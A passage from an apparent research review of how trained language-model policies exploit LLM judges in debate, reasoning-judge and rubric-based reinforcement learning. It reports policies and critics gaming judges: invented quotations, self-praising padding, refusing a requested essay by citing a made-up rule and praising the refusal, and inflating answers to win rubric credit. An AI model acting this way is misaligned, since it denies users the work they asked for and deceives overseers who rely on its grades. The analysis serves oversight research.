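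In one published example, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch letter 8 has been typed. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy correctly found that any of the 128 subsets of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile. It then assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed at once, so it answered 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the total is 704. The policy also padded its solution with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", Bob being the absent critic. The judge went through the same steps, made the same assumption and accepted the answer.

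During this training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy had learned to write solutions that made the judge reason less.

These habits carried over easily to new problems. With the exact check, the reward was much higher on training problems than on held-out ones, but the gap was smaller with a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. If so, the policy mostly exploited the judge's systematic errors.

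### Taking away the judge's reasoning

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought (the working it writes out before a verdict) and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. They expected a judge unable to solve the problems to rely more on the debate, and therefore to benefit more from extra turns by the stronger policy.

Without a critic, the policy fooled the weakened judge faster than it had fooled the standard one. A critique slowed the decline in MCC, and a rebuttal slowed it further. Held-out accuracy was also lowest without a critic, higher with a critique, and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. With both, the policy trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained under the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal had brought no benefit.

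Slower training could explain part of this order. The longer procedures spend fewer problems on training the first answer, and Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter in debate to keep training stable. A policy that changes more slowly will take more steps to find a judge's flaws, with or without a useful critic. To rule this out, they could have plotted accuracy against the distance each policy had moved from its starting point, as Gao and colleagues did, instead of against training steps. Slower training would delay the peak but shouldn't by itself raise it, so the higher peak under the standard judge suggests that the critic did more than slow training down. For the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues show curves but don't give the same pooled comparison of peaks.

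Research by Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety group, offers some support from a setting where training speed plays no part. Its researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and selected the ones a weaker judge scored highest, which imitates some of the pressure of training without updating the policy. The judge had to answer in one word. On programming problems, stronger selection lowered accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critique removed this effect. When the researchers let the judge reason, accuracy improved noticeably only in the version without a critic. A critique from a stronger model apparently supplied much of what the judge's own reasoning would have. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

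The two projects had different results on whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, selecting the most damaging critiques added little to an ordinary prompted critic. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly against a judge than picking the best of 20 samples does, and a fixed critic may stop being useful once the solver has adapted to it.

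### Falling fast or starting low

MCC fell at about the same rate under the weakened judge with a rebuttal as under the standard judge with a critique, but it started lower. Since the two policies ended up with similar accuracy, Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge degrades may matter more than its starting level, though they add that a low level slows learning.

This is plausible because a right answer earns, on average, J more reward than a wrong one. A judge with a J of 0.3 therefore pulls the policy towards right answers half as hard as one with a J of 0.6, but in the same direction. If the policy keeps finding wrong answers that the judge accepts, the pull weakens and can eventually reverse.

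The judge's starting MCC must still matter at the low end, however, since a policy can't learn anything from a judge that starts at 0, no matter how steady it is. The weakened judge evidently started well above 0, since the policy learned so much from it.

The suggestion also rests on a comparison in which both the judge and the procedure changed. In Wang's experiments, judges with a higher AUC at the start were generally harder to fool, so judges that start well may often decline slowly too. A developer can't use the rate of decline to choose a judge in advance, since measuring it requires a training run and an answer key.

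### Unable to solve the problem, or easily swayed

Kenton and colleagues wanted a judge that couldn't solve the problems alone, but they don't report how many the weakened judge could still solve. They also restricted its reasoning and response length together, so the effect of each is unknown.

Some of the results suggest that the task was too hard for the judge. Its verdicts mostly repeated the solver's reasoning when there was no critic, and its short responses returned to the mathematical details when there was a rebuttal. The judge's own ability to solve the problems was also unusually important, because it had to rule on the final answer rather than the argument. An answer may still be right after a critic exposes a bad step, and the judge has to work it out to be sure.

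Much of what swayed the weakened judge had little to do with mathematics. When the debate ended with the critique, the critic mostly bluffed. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. The judge could see the problem and the solution, and its instructions warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct work. A person who couldn't solve the problem could still check that the quoted words weren't in the solution. The solver wrote lines such as "The judge is convinced", which would hardly persuade someone who merely found the mathematics too hard.

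Other evidence suggests that removing reasoning makes a judge easier to sway. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with thinking on and off when exposed to irrelevant cues, such as the order of the answers or the name of a well-known system. It scored 83–91% without thinking and 91–94% with it, excluding a harder test of bias towards long answers. Debate can also make a judge less careful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes two pairings in which judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated its objections as testimony.

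In one transcript from the weakened-judge runs, the judge reaches the correct verdict, but its response does not show whether it would have noticed a mistake. The problem gives y = ¾x and x^y = y^x, and the solver correctly finds x and y. The critic names no error and only tells the judge to look closely at a derivative. The solver replies that the derivative is standard and correct. In four sentences, the judge restates the solver's numbers and declares them right, without any working of its own.

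Kenton and colleagues could test the two explanations by separating the problems the weakened judge can solve from those it can't. If the wrong answers it accepted were mostly to problems it couldn't solve, inability would be the more likely cause. If it accepted wrong answers just as often on problems it could solve, it was failing to use skills it had. Zhou's 4B judge accepted most wrong answers to questions it could nearly always solve, so it was failing to use its skills.

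The weakened judge was probably both worse at the mathematics and more gullible. The gullibility makes it a poor stand-in for an expert judging superhuman work, who might fail to follow the argument but would still recognise a made-up quotation.

### When the critic fools the judge

Even the standard judge was vulnerable to the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues point out in their blog post that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance, although at 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The solver's accuracy still held up at that limit.

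The team thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless some rule restrains the players. A word limit has a drawback as such a rule, since a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. Debate's success here also depended partly on researchers noticing a flaw in the judge and patching it. They could see the problem clearly because they had an answer key.

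One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by late training it rarely conceded, because agreeing with a correct solution lost it the reward. Against the standard judge, it pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Convincing the judge of the truth proved harder than winning. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the answer key to reward the critic, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When the reward instead depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial assessment.

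Another team, working at the same time, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy to debate before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Its critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language. In debates where it spoke twice, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Yet the solver's accuracy kept rising and ended higher than that of a policy trained against the same judge without a critic.

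Kenton and colleagues note that this policy had nearly mastered its easier dataset before training, and think the other team limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens for that reason. If so, the rise in accuracy is less impressive, since some of it could come from learning to solve familiar problems in fewer tokens. The other team's main comparison also used a single random seed.

The solver's accuracy can still rise while the judge gets worse if most of the judge's new mistakes are false rejections, which don't reward wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic claimed arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge accepted these claims, which lowered its MCC. The solver soon ignored its instruction to give wrong answers, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate.

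MCC gives false acceptances and false rejections equal weight, so it can't distinguish a judge fooled by the solver from one fooled by the critic. A judge fooled by the solver is much more dangerous to the policy's accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that the rate of decline in MCC is enough to predict how well training will go.

### How much this resembles human oversight

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their setup differs from people overseeing superhuman AI. Their judge and policy have similar architectures and training data, so a person overseeing a superhuman system, or a weak but trusted model overseeing a much stronger one, might fail in quite different ways. Mathematics also has definite answers, and a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on questions of value or in research with no clear result.

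They reply that the analogy may be closer than it looks, because developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. In their blog post, they call this their best guess about how AI will develop. People would then design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of grading individual answers.

This reply works better for the standard judge than for the weakened one. A developer might well use last year's smaller model as a judge, but would have little reason to stop it from reasoning, except to save money. Even the standard judge was not far behind its policy. It solved about 67% of the held-out problems, while the policy's best score under debate was 75%. On work that no person understands, the auditors would also have trouble telling whether the earlier model had judged correctly.

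## Judges with and without reasoning, checked by a stronger judge

When people can't grade a model's work, a stronger model can check a weaker judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu et al., 2026) uses this approach to compare judges that reason with judges that don't. It uses ordinary user requests for things like essays and short programs, which have no answer key. The reference grader is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI.

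The design follows the one Gao and colleagues used for reward models, and it has four steps:

1. gpt-oss-120b scores a large set of existing answers from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learn to predict those scores and become the judges.
3. Policies train with GRPO, and the judge's score is the reward. The policies start from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.
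4. gpt-oss-120b scores the trained policies' answers to new requests.

The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned, through distillation, to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote before each score. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for agreeing with gpt-oss-120b's scores.

Liu and colleagues measured each judge on a fixed test set with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

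alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement scores are multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Training on the labels made a large difference, raising the 14B non-reasoning judge from 41.7 to 87.8. Before this training, reasoning helped most of the judges considerably, but afterwards the reasoning and non-reasoning judges scored much closer together.

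### Judges that score without reasoning

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking severely. Most eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but they collapsed even with the 14B judge.

Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its original behaviour. They trained the Llama policy against the 14B judge with four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1. The policy hacked the judge in a similar way each time.

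### Policies that pleased both judges

Fixed tests such as those in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* gave some reason to expect reasoning judges to do better, and the training results at first looked even more promising. Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges got nearly the highest possible scores from those judges. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b also kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster.

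Liu and colleagues then read the policies' answers and found the same pattern in more than 100 from the Llama policy trained against the 4B judge. The policy refused the request, citing a rule it had invented to forbid exactly what the user had asked for. It then made the answer appear to end and added a passage that assessed and praised the refusal.

In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented rule, and wrote no essay. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the rule as real, concluded that refusing was correct, stated that the answer contained nothing adversarial and gave it a 9.

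After seeing similar tricks in early runs, Liu and colleagues had already marked where the answer began and ended, and had told the judges to give a very poor score to any answer crafted to win a high one. Once they knew the full scheme, they rewrote the instructions several times to target it, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

Its training should also have helped. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to resist manipulative prompts and to rank instructions by source, with the system's above the user's. But in the original set-up, the scoring rules and the policy's answer arrived in the same user message, so the ranking gave the model no reason to trust one over the other. Liu and colleagues tried putting rules in the system prompt, but this didn't solve the problem either.

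The scheme also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The policy scored lower, 39.1%, on the benchmark's harder, mostly technical questions. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark than the Llama policy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models.

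They repeated the experiment with 8B judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one. An answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Training took about six times as long, so they ran it on a smaller scale. The pattern was the same. A Llama policy trained against the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its harder questions, where o3 scored 86.8%.

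This policy had learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and to mark the other answer down for ignoring them. On the harder questions, Arena-Hard's prompt has the judge write its own answer before comparing the candidates. Prompting Zhou's judge to recompute the answer had not stopped it from accepting wrong ones, and Arena-Hard's instruction can fail too. In a published example about a short program, GPT-4.1 presented the policy's program as its own answer and then judged the policy's answer entirely correct. To make the instruction work, a developer might have to hide the candidates until the judge has answered.

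### What the reasoning judges had learned

Liu and colleagues varied the reasoning judges in several ways to find out why the policies trained against them scored so well with gpt-oss-120b.

Liu and colleagues treated reasoning effort as a factor with three levels. A keyword in the instructions to gpt-oss-120b sets its effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI reports that the model solved 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% of a set of contest mathematics problems at the three levels, without tools. Liu and colleagues collected the model's reasoning at each level and trained a separate 8B judge on each collection. The judges' own reasoning averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

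Policies got high rewards from the low-effort judge sooner than from the medium-effort one, and they hacked it more severely. Gpt-oss-120b scored the policies trained with the medium-effort judge higher, especially those starting from Qwen2.5, but on average they scored lower than those trained with the high-effort judge.

The effort levels differed in more than the length of the reasoning. For the low and medium judges, Liu and colleagues kept only the cases in which gpt-oss-120b reached the same decision as it had at high effort. The low-effort judge therefore had fewer examples to learn from, about 125,000 compared with roughly 165,000 for each of the others, and its examples probably left out many of the hard cases.

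Another test removed the distillation step. The 4B and 8B judges still reasoned, but they were trained only by reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b's scores, not on the reasoning behind those scores. Policies hacked these judges much as they had hacked the non-reasoning ones. An ordinary 4B Qwen3 model that reasoned but had no training on the scores also helped little. It soon gave the policies higher rewards, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b improved only slightly.

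Finally, Liu and colleagues gave a 14B non-reasoning judge another form of help from the stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which wrote a rubric (a list of points to check) for each request. The judge used these rubrics in both training and grading. Agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies hacked this judge too.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
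|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.1 | Stayed low despite high training rewards |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | Stayed low despite high training rewards |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |
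| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than at low effort |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to learn from the stronger judge's reasoning, and that more reasoning effort trains stronger policies. But the "stronger" policies they inspected had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge. A judge that closely imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may pick up its mistakes as well as its skills, and a policy that learns to fool the imitation can then fool the original. On this reading, the results at the three effort levels reflect how closely each judge resembles gpt-oss-120b, and may be weak evidence of how well each one oversees. Reading the answers of the policies trained with the medium-effort judge would help decide between the two explanations. If those policies scored lower but still wrote the essays users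 asked for, the medium-effort judge was the better overseer.

### Almost equal agreement, very different results

On the test set, the rubric-aided judge had an agreement of 89.7 and the high-effort reasoning judge 89.3, so anyone choosing between them would have called it a tie or picked the rubric-aided judge. But when gpt-oss-120b graded the policies trained against each judge, scores collapsed for those trained against the rubric-aided judge and kept improving for those trained against the reasoning judge.

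Those two judges also differ in size. The pair of 4B judges is a closer comparison because both started from the same model and both reasoned. Their agreement was 85.1 without distillation and 85.9 with it, and the results of their policies differed just as much.

A fixed test set contains answers that ordinary models wrote before anyone trained a policy against the judge. If one test answer in 10,000 praised itself as the Llama policy learned to do, a judge that always misgraded such answers would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. After training, nearly every answer may contain such a passage. The policy's reward depends on how the judge grades these new answers, which its average accuracy on the old ones doesn't measure.

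Other studies have found the same gap in settings where the outcome is easier to trust. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and the more specialised RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Both judges gave steadily rising rewards to an 8B policy, but the policy improved under Qwen3-14B and got much worse under RRM-32B. The policy's evaluation included mathematics, science and coding tests with checkable answers, so an easily fooled reference judge can't explain the whole difference.

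Lai and colleagues examined the reasons the judges gave. RRM-32B often picked the better answer for a poor reason, such as its bulleted layout rather than its sympathy for an upset user. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges they tested, accuracy alone correlated only weakly with how well the trained policies did (0.22 to 0.38). When they counted a verdict as correct only if the reason also matched, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. However, the set of judges was small, and on one benchmark their accuracy ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which is too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much.

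A judge's reasons can also show which trick it is likely to fall for. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the human experts' reasons a judge also found. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's score for matching human reasons was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user wanted advertisements within a limit of 100, which the experts took to mean characters. Both models preferred the correct response, but o3 checked the lengths, whereas o3-mini gave credit because the response had described itself as under 100 characters. A policy trained against a judge like o3-mini could earn that credit by claiming to keep to the limit without doing so. The Llama policy exploited much the same habit when it praised its own refusals.

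Agreement on a fixed set still has some use. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training. It finds that accuracy is a better guide when the judge only picks the best of several answers, probably because the model doesn't change in response to the judge and its answers stay ordinary. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes part of the mismatch between accuracy and training results to accuracy counting every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no harm in training and a few even help. Weighting errors by their harm usually made accuracy correlate better with training results, but the correlation could still be weak.

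### When the reference grader has the same flaw

A reference score can reveal reward hacking only if the reference grader gives low scores to the outputs that the training grader wrongly scores highly. If both graders have the same flaw, both scores rise, and the plot looks the same as it would for a policy that had really improved.

Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that reasoning judges solve a problem that non-reasoning judges can't, even though the scores alone would suggest it. A policy that refuses to write an ordinary essay is less useful than the model it started as. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges may even have been more useful at their peak, but gpt-oss-120b's scores can't settle this, because gpt-oss-120b also gave top marks to the refusals.

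Raychev and colleagues got the opposite ranking for creative writing. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but judges without reasoning trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their reference grader also answered without reasoning. In both studies, the better-performing judges worked like the reference grader. Raychev and colleagues say their reference grader and the winning judges may have shared the same preferences, in which case some of the advantage would be an artefact. When they had a different, larger Qwen3 judge compare the best outputs, it chose those from policies trained under judges without reasoning in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the question.

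The two studies may conflict less than their headline results suggest. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on verdicts, without a stronger judge's reasoning to imitate. Liu and colleagues' judges also did badly when trained that way. In the creative-writing study, more of this training raised a 4B reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version trained a worse policy. Both results are what one would expect if training on verdicts alone lets a judge reach them by unreliable methods.

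Some independent evidence suggests that gpt-oss-120b itself takes such routes. In Lai and colleagues' tests, it was about as accurate as GPT-5 with reasoning on one benchmark (76.5% against 76.0%), but the reasons for 37.9% of its correct verdicts didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 11.7% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference reasons and also decided whether the judges' reasons matched, so some of the mismatches may be valid reasons that Gemini didn't give. Even so, a researcher could run a check like this on a reference grader before relying on it.

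Another precaution is to use several reference graders. Liu and colleagues recommend this, along with training judges on adversarial answers. GPT-4.1's verdicts on Arena-Hard show that using a different model is not always enough, and a panel that required three model families to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that Zhou's policy had learned to write. Including some tasks with checkable answers among the open-ended ones would also help, because a policy that had started refusing requests would do badly on those tasks however judges rated its refusals.

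The mistakes in this experiment don't look much like those of an overseer judging work it can't understand. Noticing that an essay is missing takes no expertise, and gpt-oss-120b could easily have written one. It failed because it accepted the answer's description of itself. The distilled judges also learned from the reasoning of a more capable judge, which an overseer of superhuman work could not do.

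The failure to notice the deception is more relevant to superhuman work. Liu and colleagues discovered it by reading about a hundred answers, which was enough because the fault was obvious. If the policy had instead learned to write long proofs with a subtle error that both judges missed, they might have found nothing in the same reading and counted the rising scores as a success for reasoning judges.

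## A cheap and an expensive grader applying the same rubric

A single overall score for an essay doesn't show where the judge went wrong. With a rubric, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is

reward = weight of the credited criteria ÷ weight of all criteria

An answer that gets credit for criteria with weights of 5 and 3 earns 0.67 on a rubric with a total weight of 12. Developers use rubric rewards in fields such as medicine, where most questions have no answer key.

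*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a cheap, weak grader with an expensive, strong one applying the same rubrics. The team, at the data company Scale AI, trained a Qwen2.5 policy with 7 billion parameters four times, once with each grader on medical questions and once with each on science questions. Within each subject, only the grader differed. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues' policies had deceived with invented rules. The reference grader was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, chosen to reduce dependence on any one model.

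Before training, they compared each grader's verdicts on the policy's answers with the panel's majority vote:

| Grader | Subject | Agreement | Undeserved credits | Undeserved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

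These figures are shares of all verdicts, so the figures for undeserved credit are not false-positive rates in the usual sense. The graders differed less on a separate set of answers labeled by human experts. On a 100-point scale that weighs passes and fails equally, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, about the same as the panel's members, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can mix real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy every 25 training steps and looked only at criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

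exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the grader credited criteria 1 and 2 at step 100, and credits 1, 3, 4 and 5 at step 125. The newly credited criteria are 3, 4 and 5, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members accept criterion 3 and reject criterion 4, and they split over criterion 5. The exploitation rate is 3 ÷ (5 + 3 + 2) = 30%. Criterion 5 doesn't count as a wrong credit because one panel member accepted it, so the measured rate is probably too low. The calculation leaves out criterion 1 because the grader had already credited it at step 100, even if that credit was wrong.

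Under GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The rate rose in medicine partly because the policy ran out of real improvements, which left the wrong credits as a larger share of a smaller total. The panel's score under the weak grader rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. The number of wrong credits also grew.

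HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave similar results with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained policy scored 0.214. Under the weak grader, its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong grader, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak run lost 25% of its gain, but their figures give 19%.

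They also repeated the weak medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but for all three sizes the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy didn't exploit the grader noticeably faster. Each configuration had only one training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

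The strong grader's advantage may not hold when a rubric is used in other ways. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. On a HealthBench test that cut off long answers, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208, below both the untrained model (0.266) and the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini (0.296). Nearly all the answers from the GPT-OSS-120B policy had become long enough to be cut off. The judges in this experiment read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, with little or no reasoning. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which may have favoured the policy trained with it. In *QUBRIC* (2026), policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a frontier model were of similar quality.

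### Stopping without a better grader

The exploitation rate depends on a panel that is better than the training grader, and an overseer of superhuman work would have no such panel. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubric. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

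gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would with the rubric in view. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak grader, the training reward was still rising at that point, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

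This is useful to a developer who can afford only a cheap grader, but it still depends on someone knowing enough to write a good rubric.

### Seven times as many errors in the same proportions

Across the four runs, the graders gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and wrote a sentence on why the grader had failed. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, then sorted the sentences into six types. The examples here are invented:

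| Type of failure | Share | Example of an undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part | 32.9% | The criterion asks for a dose and a daily maximum, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Incomplete list | about 3% | It asks for three warning signs, and the answer gives two |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | It asks for a statement that an illness is contagious, and the answer only advises staying at home |
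| Missing support | 16.6% | It asks for advice to rest and the reason, and the answer gives only the advice |
| Substituted concept | about 8% | It asks about a viral infection, and the answer describes a bacterial one |
| Right topic only | 21.1% | It asks for a statement that a drug raises blood pressure, and the answer says to monitor blood pressure |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. The mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders and changed little during training or between subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect general limits of grading by rubric rather than weaknesses of one model.

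If that is right, a weakened grader makes the same kinds of errors as a better one, only more often, so a cheap grader would be a good model of a better one and give researchers more errors to study. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, offer some support from a test that involved no training. They took the most confident mistakes of Jev, a cheap classifier that gives verdicts without writing any text, and gave the same items to three language models that cost 29 to 325 times as much to run. The language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95% of the mistakes. But human raters had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the "mistakes" may be doubtful labels.

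The other possibility is that the six types are too coarse to show a difference. Nearly all the criteria concern whether an answer contains something. When a grader wrongly says that it does, the answer will usually contain part of the thing, imply it, or contain something similar. The six types fall into these three broad groups, and almost any careless or confused grader would make errors in all three. The types also overlap, since advice without its reason could count as a missing part or as missing support.

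The instructions to GPT-5.4 removed more detail by limiting it to the logical structure of each failure and barring any mention of the topic. Suppose GPT-4o-mini accepted the wrong infection because it lacked the knowledge to tell the two apart, while GPT-OSS-120B had the knowledge but read carelessly. GPT-5.4 would describe both errors as a substituted concept. The method therefore loses the distinction between missing knowledge and careless reading, which is the one that matters for superhuman work.

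Mahmoud and colleagues don't report whether people would have sorted the failures the same way. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) gives a reason to check. In that project, a model sorted failures into categories that occurred together in half of all cases. Giving it the exact instructions the human raters had used raised its agreement with them from 0.15 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

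Differences between graders appear when researchers sort criteria by type. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments of coding agents' work with human labels. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about equally accurate on whether the agent had done the task (86.4% and 86.0%), but on criteria about how it had used its tools, GPT-5.4 scored 89.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1%. In *RubricEval* (2026), every judge had trouble with some types of criteria, such as document structure, while GPT-4o was particularly weak at checking the order of items.

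The sevenfold difference in the amount of error is therefore much better established than the claim that both graders make the same kinds of errors. A more direct test would have both graders score the same answers and compare their errors item by item. If the weak grader also made nearly all of the strong grader's errors, the first reading would be much better supported.

Either way, the policy could learn to cause these errors. In medicine, its answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak grader and 2.8 times under the strong one. A lenient grader has more chances to find a match in an answer that touches on more topics.

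*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made such habits less rewarding. It also used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 20 times the price, as the reference grader. By step 600 in medicine, GPT-4o-mini was wrongly giving an 8-billion-parameter policy credit on 41.5% of all criteria and wrongly denying it credit on only 2.5%. Hiding a random half of each rubric from the reward at every step raised the average reference score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best score during training hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science.

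Hiding criteria doesn't improve the grader's medical knowledge. Yang and colleagues think it works because a stock layout or phrase no longer earns a reward every time, though they say they haven't established this. If they are right, at least part of the damage came from particular grading errors that the policy had found, rather than from the grader's general lack of skill.

### What the rubric left out

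A better grader fixed only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained policy's medical answers with those of the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The panel chose the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when given the rubrics, but chose the untrained policy on 78.4% without them.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric | Untrained | Trained |
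|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

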